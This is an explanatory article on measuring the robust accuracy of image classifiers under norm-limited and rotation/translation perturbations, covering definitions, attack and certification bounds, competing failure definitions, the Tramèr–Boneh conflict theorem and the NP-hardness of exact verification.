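# Robust accuracy of image classifiers under L-infinity, L2, rotation and translation perturbations

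## What robust accuracy is

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in a specified set. The set might contain every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most a small amount, or every rotation of up to 30 degrees. The same classifier can score very differently on these two sets.

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled images, then score it on a test set of labelled images not used in training. Most results in this field come from three public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on), and its test set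 has 10,000 images. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers scale them to a fixed size such as 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image at 224 by 224 is a list of 150,528.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robustness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% when each pixel value could change by at most about 3% of its range.

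An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it, and an attack is a procedure that searches for one. The best-known defense is adversarial training. Throughout training, an attack alters the training images to raise the classifier's loss, the error score that training is meant to lower. The classifier then learns from the altered images with their original labels.

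### The formula

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, y for the correct label, and S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning all the images that the evaluation allows x to become. For a test set of N images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in S(x_i) \,\}$$

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, so the formula counts the images that the classifier labels correctly everywhere in S(x) and divides by N. One wrong answer in S(x) is enough to exclude an image from the count, and further wrong answers make no difference. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the same definition in words, and its public leaderboard ranks classifiers by an estimate of robust accuracy.

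Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. A measured robust accuracy above clean accuracy therefore shows that the attack missed some errors. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked an ImageNet classifier with rotations and shifts by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The classifier's measured accuracy under this attack was 66.05%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 65.96%. The attack started each search at a random rotation and shift, and did not necessarily try the original image. When they tested a whole grid of rotations and shifts instead, the same classifier's accuracy was 32.90%.

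The formula also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. Some defences add random noise inside the classifier, so its answer can differ from one run to the next and "correct for every change" has no single meaning. Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their leaderboard partly for this reason.

### Budgets and norms

Most work defines the perturbation set by limiting the perturbation's size. A perturbation δ is the list of numbers that an attacker adds to the image, one for each pixel value, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for a 32×32 color image is straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions.

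$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The budget ε is the largest size that the evaluation allows, and all perturbations within the budget form a ball around the image. (Under L-infinity the "ball" is a cube.)

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, and they write L-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 means that each value may move up or down by at most 8 on the original scale. The usual budgets on the RobustBench leaderboard are 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L-infinity for ImageNet.

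The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different perturbations. Under L-infinity, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by eight levels at once, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Under L2, an attacker can change a single value by 127 levels, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit, but can change all the values equally by only about 2.3 levels. Neither ball contains the other, so robust accuracy under one norm is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy under the other.

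Under either norm, the perturbed image must also be valid, with every value still between 0 and 1, so a value already at 1 can only decrease. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) include this condition in the attacker's problem in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues explain in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that it applies because a classifier is not required to label inputs that are not images.

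When a norm measures perturbation size, robust accuracy can also be defined using r, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on a given test image. No perturbation of size ε or less fools the classifier exactly when r > ε, so robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with r > ε. Scionis and colleagues define it this way. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation has r = 0 and fails at every budget, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy. For example, if four images have r equal to 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0, 50% at 8/255 (about 0.031) and 25% at 0.05. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which can only stay level or fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

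In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-limited attacker is a poor match for actual threats. They defend using norms because a norm defines the allowed perturbations precisely enough for different people to test the same claim, and because a classifier that fails against this limited attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A classifier that withstands norm-limited attacks may still fail against realistic ones.

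### Rotations and translations

A slightly rotated photograph looks almost the same to a person, yet nearly every pixel value in it may have changed, often by a lot. Rotations and translations therefore need their own perturbation set. Engstrom and colleagues describe it with three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

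$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u \qquad\qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The image is rotated about its centre and then shifted. For example, a rotation of 30 degrees followed by a horizontal shift of 3 pixels moves a pixel ten places to the right of the centre to (11.66, 5). This position falls between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. In their main experiments, they use black to fill the empty areas that rotating and shifting leave along the borders. In side experiments, they fill these areas with a mirror image of the nearby content, or add a black margin around the image beforehand so that none of it leaves the frame.

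These implementation details are part of the perturbation set. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a classifier with one way of filling the empty pixels and tested it with the other, it lost a good deal of accuracy. The ranges of the three parameters limit the size of the perturbation, as ε does for a norm. In their main experiments, the angle ranges up to 30 degrees in either direction and each shift up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

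### Worst case, average case and attack success

A small example shows the difference between several numbers that are easy to confuse. The table gives a classifier's answers for five test images under each of four allowed shifts, one of which is no shift.

| Image | No shift | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| B | correct | correct | correct | correct |
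| C | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| D | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers in the first column, which is four of five, or 80%. The average accuracy over shifts is the share of correct answers among all twenty, which is fourteen of twenty, or 70%. Robust accuracy is the share of rows with no errors. Only rows A and B have none, so it is two of five, or 40%.

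Many papers report an attack success rate instead. For attacks that aim at any wrong answer, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes this rate over the images that the classifier got right before the attack. Here those are the four images A to D, and an attack that tries every shift makes the classifier get two of them wrong, so the success rate is 50%. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail, 80% × 50% = 40%. A success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. With the same 50% success rate, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of 45%, and one with 60% would have 30%.

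Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly on real classifiers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested by Engstrom and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.62%. Its accuracy fell to 60.93% under one random rotation and shift per image, and to 2.80% under the worst combination on their grid. Average accuracy can also exceed clean accuracy, though worst-case accuracy never can. Another of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, scored 90.02% on the unmodified test set and 90.92% on a randomly transformed one.

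If nobody is trying to fool the classifier, a user arguably needs to know its average error rate under ordinary disturbances. RobustBench scores common corruptions such as blur by averaging over types and severities. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) likewise measures the probability that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation, and contrasts this with worst-case robustness. Averages also take little compute to estimate, since a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are usually enough.

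Random sampling cannot rule out rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so a tester would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. An attack that searches for the failure may find it. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is also some evidence about random accidents, so the worst case is informative even for people who face no adversary.

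### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the attack in the example never tries the upward shift. It fools the classifier on image C but not on image D, so the measured accuracy is 60%, although the robust accuracy is 40%. A perturbation that fools the classifier proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the perturbed image. An attack that finds no such perturbation may have missed one. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that the attack stays within the perturbation set and that images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation count as failures. A better attack can lower this bound but not raise it.

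Using several attacks helps only if their results are combined image by image. Suppose one attack breaks only image C and another breaks only image D. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, so reporting the lower of the two accuracies still gives 60%. Counting an image as broken when either attack breaks it gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues ask for this per-image accounting. AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, does it automatically because it runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

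Checking every possible perturbation of an image is infeasible under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to seventeen settings, from eight levels down to eight levels up, so the number of combinations can have about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy for norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method avoids a running time that, in general, grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Rotations and translations have only three parameters between them, so a grid search can come close to the true worst case.

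A certification method tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because a proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe. Suppose a method finds a proof for A but not for B, and the lazy attack breaks only C. Then A is proven, C and E count as failures, and B and D are undecided, so the true value lies between 20% and 60%. The gap between the two bounds is the share of undecided images, and it can be wide on real networks. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound because, they argue, lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, particularly for classifiers not trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof also covers only the images it was run on, so it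 gives no guarantee for the next image a user supplies.

Some papers include the attack in the definition of robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs that stay correct under a fixed attack of 20 gradient steps from each of three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image. The paper's ordinarily trained classifier got 0 of 10,000 images right at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Those zeros are exact under either definition, since accuracy cannot be lower. A score of 50%, however, would be exact under the fixed-attack definition but only an upper bound under the usual one, with an unknown gap between it and the true value.

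Robust accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows, because whether S(x) contains a fooling image depends only on the classifier and the set. The attacker's knowledge does affect how close an attack comes to measuring the true robust accuracy. A white-box attack may use the classifier's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack can use only the classifier's outputs or a substitute classifier. The perturbation set and the assumed knowledge together make up the threat model. Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume white-box access, because a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse is false.

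### What counts as a failure

So far "wrong" has meant that the classifier's answer on the changed image differs from the label of the original. This is a choice. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states flatly that no universally agreed definition exists for adversarial risk, the error-rate counterpart of robust accuracy. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the candidates by what they compare the new answer with:

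- the true label of the original image ("corrupted instance", the definition in the formula above);
- the classifier's own answer on the original image ("prediction change");
- the true label of the changed image ("error region").

The choice of definition can change the score in the five-image example. If the classifier gives image E the same wrong label under all four shifts, its prediction never changes, so E counts as robust under the prediction-change definition. The score rises from 40% to 60%, even though the classifier never labels E correctly. Suppose instead that the upward shift pushes the identifying part of image D out of the frame, and the classifier's label correctly describes what remains. Under the error-region definition, D is not a failure, and the score is again 60%.

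All three definitions agree when the classifier is right on every original image and no allowed change alters the true label. When an allowed change can alter the true label, they can disagree completely. Diochnos and colleagues work with strings of random bits, where the true label is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose there are ten such bits and the classifier has learned the rule perfectly. Under the error-region definition, no attack can succeed, because the classifier is right about every string the attacker could produce. Under the other two definitions, an attack succeeds as soon as the classifier's answer flips, which takes about five changed bits on average because about half of the ten start as 0. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default.

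*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism. Two nearly identical images can have different true labels, so a classifier that is right about both has to change its answer somewhere between them. The standard definition can count that correct change as an error. The paper's definition counts a failure only if the classifier was correct on the original image, a reference labeller (human vision, for photographs) gives the changed image the same label as before, and the classifier now disagrees. In the five-image example, if no shift alters what a person would see, this adversarial risk is 40%, because C and D count but E was misclassified before any shift. With such harmless perturbations, the risk equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so the new definition adds information only when the perturbation set is large enough to change what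 the image shows.

The objection seems right in principle, but researchers mostly use the original label anyway. Liu (2026) explains in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* that they do so because nobody has the true label of the changed image. An attack may produce thousands of candidate images for every test image, and no one is going to look at them all. The standard remedy is to keep the perturbation budget small enough that the label should stay the same, which is how Croce and colleagues justify theirs. Only experiments with people can show whether it does. Muthukumar and colleagues describe standard robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness, and they add that requiring too much stability forces wrong answers.

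Definitions are inconsistent, even within single papers. Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as a perturbed input that changes the model's prediction, but the accuracies in their tables count correct predictions. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly.

### What a complete report states

A robust accuracy without its conditions is close to meaningless. The checklist of Carlini and colleagues covers most of what a reader needs, and the parameters of rotations and translations add a few entries:

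- The dataset, the number of test images and the clean accuracy on those same images. The number matters because evaluations often use a sample; Dong and colleagues, for instance, used 1,000 ImageNet images.
- The perturbation set. For a norm, this means the norm, the budget and the pixel scale, since an ε of 8 and an ε of 8/255 may be the same thing. For rotations and translations it means the ranges of angle and shift, the interpolation, and the way the borders are filled.
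- What the attacker knows, and whether any wrong label counts as success or only a particular one.
- The attacks with all their settings (steps, step sizes, random starts), and whether the evaluator combined their results image by image. For a certified figure, the proof method.
- The definition of failure, and whether the percentage is out of all test images or only those the classifier got right at first.
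- Whether the number is an upper bound, a lower bound or an average.
- Accuracy under attack at a range of budgets, continued until it reaches zero. With a large enough budget an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so a classifier that still scores well at that point has exposed a fault in the attack.

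## What theory says about norms, rotations and translations

Some relations between robust accuracies hold for every classifier because they depend only on the perturbation sets. If one set contains another, robust accuracy on the larger set can't be higher than on the smaller one. For example, robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

### How the norm balls fit together

For any perturbation δ of an image with d pixel values,

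$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The L2 and L-infinity norms are equal when δ changes a single value, and the L2 norm is √d times the L-infinity norm when δ changes all d values by the same amount. An L2 ball therefore fits inside an L-infinity ball only if its budget is no larger, and contains the L-infinity ball only if its budget is at least √d times as large. Between those limits, neither ball contains the other. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives this condition in a general form that covers other norms. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets fall between the limits, as do the ImageNet budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 3.0 for L2.

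| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Smallest L2 ball containing that L-infinity ball | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L-infinity ball inside that L2 ball | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Largest change to one value under the L2 budget | half the range | the full range |

An ImageNet attacker with an L2 budget of 3.0 could change nine values from 0 to 1, while the L-infinity budget would limit the change in each value to less than a sixtieth of that range.

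These figures limit how far a result under one norm carries over to another. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5 is a lower bound on L-infinity robust accuracy only up to a budget of 2.3/255. In the other direction, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) points out that robustness under L-infinity is enough for robustness under the other norms. This holds when the budgets are numerically equal, but the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is about sixteen times the L-infinity one.

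*Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) makes a related argument, based on volume, that a defence against L2 attacks is unlikely to work against L-infinity attacks, and vice versa. As the number of dimensions grows, the overlap between an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball becomes a vanishing share of their volume. At the CIFAR-10 budgets, a random point in the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of about 1.0, twice the L2 budget, so practically none of that ball lies inside the L2 ball, though roughly a fifth of the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball. But volume is weak evidence about the worst case, because an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random. The worst case depends on the position of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface on which its answer changes.

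### Distance to a linear boundary

A flat decision boundary is the easiest to analyse, and a linear classifier has one. A linear classifier with weights w multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of this score. The margin m is how far the score lies from zero on the correct side. A perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of the products w<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>, and the attacker needs a change of m in the wrong direction.

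Under an L-infinity budget ε, the best attack moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is the L1 norm of w. Under an L2 budget, the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight, which changes the score by ε times the L2 norm of w. (The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other choice does better.) Setting each change equal to m gives the distance from the image to the boundary:

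$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1} \qquad\qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}$$

Each norm on the perturbation has a "dual" norm on the weights, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this duality gives both the best attack and the distance. The formulas ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so the true distances are at least as large as the formulas give.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights of size 1, and an image has a margin of 60. The L1 norm of the weights is 3,072 and the L2 norm is 55.4, so the distances to the decision boundary are about 5/255 in L-infinity and 1.08 in L2. The image withstands every L2 perturbation of size 0.5 but fails under L-infinity at 8/255. Now suppose that only one weight is nonzero, with size 1, and the margin is 0.3. Both norms are 1, so both distances are 0.3. This is almost ten times the L-infinity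 budget but less than the L2 budget, so the image now withstands the L-infinity perturbations but fails under L2.

The ratio between the two distances, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, is the same for every image. If it is above sixteen, every image that withstands L-infinity at 8/255 also withstands L2 at 0.5. If it is below sixteen, every image that withstands the L2 budget also withstands the L-infinity one. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio is close to √(2/π) times √d, or about 44 for CIFAR-10, so the L-infinity budget is stricter. It is also stricter on ImageNet, where the ratio is about 310 and the budgets of 4/255 and 3.0 differ by a factor of 191. L2 is the harder test only when a linear classifier concentrates its weight on few pixels.

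It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) cites experiments in which network boundaries near the data were flat in almost all directions, which would make the linear case a fair guide over short distances. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* argues that linear classifiers are not enough to understand the role of the norm. Switching norms only stretches a linear classifier's robustness curve horizontally, but the paper finds that with the curved boundary x₂ = x₁² it can also change the curve's shape, depending on where the data lie.

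In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study two classes that fill concentric spheres. For each norm, they take the boundary whose points are equally far from both classes. The L2 boundary is the sphere halfway between them. The L-infinity boundary comes much closer to the inner sphere near the coordinate axes, because L-infinity balls are cubes whose corners reach the outer sphere early. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their formula puts the L-infinity boundary within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere at its closest, compared with 0.15 for the L2 boundary. They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms.

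That conclusion depends on what "optimal" means. Any boundary between these spheres must cross the diagonal where all coordinates are equal, and there the gap between the classes is 0.0134 in L-infinity. So no boundary can stay more than 0.0067 away in L-infinity from every point of both classes. The halfway sphere achieves exactly 0.0067, which makes it the best possible in both norms if boundaries are judged by their distance to the closest point. The example shows that a boundary suited to L-infinity can be poor in L2, but it doesn't rule out a single boundary that serves both.

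### The size of a shift

A small translation can produce a large L-infinity or L2 distance. If a greyscale image has a vertical edge 20 pixels long, black on one side and white on the other, moving the edge by one pixel changes 20 pixels by the full range. The L-infinity distance is then 1 and the L2 distance is √20, about 4.5, which are 32 times and 9 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. (In colour, with three values per pixel, the L2 distance is about 7.7.) For the shift to fit within the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the two sides of the edge could differ by at most eight levels of brightness, a difference a person would barely notice.

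In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, shifted and rescaled every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each copy lay from its original. No copy was close enough to fall within the norm budgets. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a blind spot of norm-limited attackers, since a classifier might withstand every such attacker and still fail when the image moves by one pixel. It also describes a measure that ranks the changes differently, by how unevenly the pixels move across the image, so a uniform shift of the whole image has size zero.

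A set of rotations and translations also doesn't contain a norm ball, because three parameters can't reproduce independent changes to 3,072 values. Since neither set contains the other, inclusion doesn't bound a classifier's accuracy on one by its accuracy on the other. Its accuracy on rotations and translations could be far above or far below its L-infinity accuracy.

The two linear classifiers above show how that could happen. If all 3,072 weights are +1, the classifier measures total brightness. A shift changes the total only slightly, at the borders, but an attacker who darkens every pixel slightly will fool the classifier. Small changes in brightness barely affect the classifier with a single weight, but a one-pixel shift puts a different pixel under that weight.

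### What two separate scores imply about their union

Union accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in several sets. Separate scores on two sets give only a range for it. Union accuracy can't exceed the lower score, and it equals that score when every image that is robust to the harder set is also robust to the easier one. It is lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. For example, with scores of 70% and 60%, the classifier fails on 30% and 40% of the images. These failures cover 70% of the images if they don't overlap, so union accuracy can be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

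The clean accuracy c narrows the range, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation is a failure under both sets:

$$\max(0,\; a+b-c) \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

If clean accuracy is 90% in the example, union accuracy is at least 40%.

Real classifiers fall at different places in the range. Rowe and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L-infinity attacks alone, and it scored 51.2% under L-infinity attacks and 15.5% under rotations and translations. The bounds allow a union accuracy of 0% to 15.5%, and the measured value was 9.5%. Another of their classifiers, trained on L-infinity attacks, spatial attacks and combinations of the two, scored 49.5% under L-infinity attacks and 76.0% under rotations and translations, with a clean accuracy of 83.7%. The bounds allow 41.8% to 49.5%, and its union accuracy was 49.2%, so nearly all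 of its spatial failures were also L-infinity failures, which can't be inferred from the separate scores.

### A theorem on conflicting perturbations

The bounds limit what is possible given a classifier's scores on two perturbation sets, but they don't establish whether any classifier can score well on both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data, no classifier can do so.

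The data are artificial, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but a classifier can predict the label very reliably from the sum of all d.

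In this example, d = 10,000, α = 4 and p₀ = 95%, so η = 0.04. The table shows two simple classifiers, one that uses only the strong feature and one that adds up the weak features. The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the sizes of its changes.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, ε = 0.08 | L1, ε = 2 | L2, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

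The theorem states that no classifier of any kind escapes this conflict. Under L-infinity with ε = 2η and L1 with ε = 2, the average of the two error rates is at least one half, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same label. The proof needs only two particular perturbations:

1. The L-infinity perturbation subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. Their mean goes from yη to −yη, so they now look exactly like the weak features of the opposite label. The strong feature stays as it was.
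2. The L1 perturbation replaces x₀ by −x₀. This changes one feature by 2 and makes it look like the strong feature of the opposite label. The weak features stay as they were.
3. Take examples labelled +1 after the L-infinity perturbation. Their strong feature points to +1 and their weak features to −1. Examples labelled −1 after the L1 perturbation look the same: the strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones still point to −1. The two groups have identical distributions.
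4. A classifier that answers +1 on a share p of such inputs is right on a share p of the first group and 1 − p of the second. The same holds for the mirror-image pair of groups.
5. Adding these up, the accuracies under the two perturbations sum to exactly 100%. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the sum.

More data or a larger network would not help, because the perturbed inputs no longer contain the information needed to tell the groups apart. Union accuracy is also at most 50%, since it can't exceed the average of the two scores.

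Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual. The proof still works for L2 because the perturbation in step 2 changes a single feature by 2, so its L2 norm is also 2. The bound therefore holds for L-infinity at 2η paired with L2 at 2. The last column of the table shows that the L2 budget alone is manageable in this example.

In the model for rotations and translations, the features lie on a grid and x₀ is itself noisy, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. A spatial perturbation rearranges the features so that x₀ ends up in one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. Because the weak features are interchangeable, the attacker gains only by moving x₀.

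Moving x₀ doesn't change its value, so the proof has to imitate the opposite label another way. If the attacker swaps x₀ into a random one of the N positions, it is hard to pick out among the noisy values. The result is statistically close to an input with no strong feature, and the difference shrinks like 1/√N. The same swap makes inputs whose strong feature points the other way almost indistinguishable from these. The attacker can therefore hide x₀ and then reverse the hiding step for the opposite label, which moves a noisy value that happens to match that label into the original position. Together, the two steps still move x₀ to one of only N positions, so the pairing argument works as before, and the average error is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N.

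With N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error of at most 8% under L-infinity perturbations, and another has an error of at most 5% under spatial perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh estimate by simulation that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

An attacker might also combine the two kinds of perturbation on one image. Tramèr and Boneh show that splitting a budget between two norms gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because the change in its score is a weighted average of the changes from the two pure attacks. Splitting the budget between L-infinity and a spatial perturbation can do more damage than either alone. Rowe and colleagues allow the attacker both budgets in full, with x₀ able to reach an eighth of all positions, and prove that no linear classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy on almost the same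 data. Their proof does not cover deeper networks.

### What the theorem leaves open for real images

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks may be vulnerable because they rely on superficial statistics that resemble the weak features.

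The proof depends heavily on the budgets. In the numerical example, if the L-infinity budget is lowered from 0.08 to 0.02, the sum of the weak features keeps its original sign most of the time. A classifier that uses this sum then scores 97.7% under L-infinity and over 99.9% under L1, so the conflict disappears. Whether 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is more like 0.08 or 0.02 is an empirical question. At 2η the perturbation turns the weak features into real evidence for the wrong label, whereas researchers choose image budgets that leave the true label unchanged. If people can still name the object after either perturbation, the image still contains enough information to identify it, and a classifier that is robust to both is at least possible.

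The spatial version also treats a shift as only rearranging values, whereas real shifts push content out of the frame, fill the border and often interpolate between pixels. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) gives some evidence that this difference matters. It tested ImageNet networks with exact invariance to cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. Their advantage over less strict variants was much smaller under shifts that crop or interpolate. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly related, unlike the model's independent weak features, so a network can recognise a shape wherever it moves.

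Other data produce no conflict. In a setting analysed in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), the best L2 classifier uses a single coordinate. As with the single-weight classifier above, its distances in L2 and L-infinity are equal, so it is also the best L-infinity classifier at the same numerical budget. The theorem therefore makes a conflict plausible for images but does not establish one. When Tramèr and Boneh trained real networks against several perturbation types, error usually rose by 5 to 10 points, far less than would reduce the networks to guessing.

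### Why exact computation is hard

The proofs that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard concern networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each image, the problem is to decide whether the norm ball around it contains an image that the network misclassifies. A "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the misclassified image. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

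The usual proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A formula contains yes/no variables and a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of the form "this variable is yes" or "this variable is no". The puzzle is to find values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact translation of the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, like a pixel value. Each clause gets four ReLU units: three add 1/3 for every condition that holds, and the fourth subtracts any amount by which their total exceeds 1/3. A satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best setting of 0s and 1s. With ten clauses, the largest possible output is 10/3 if the puzzle has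 a solution and at most 3 if it has none. A program that could always determine quickly whether some input pushes the output above 3 would solve 3SAT quickly.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves hardness for perturbation sets that limit each value separately, which is the L-infinity case, and credits the result essentially to earlier work by Katz and colleagues. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives the proof for a single layer. Approximation can also be hard. For the L1 norm, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest perturbation that fools a network with n units.

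Computer scientists generally expect that in some cases where no fooling image exists, there is no short proof of that fact. This is one reason a certification method can leave images undecided.

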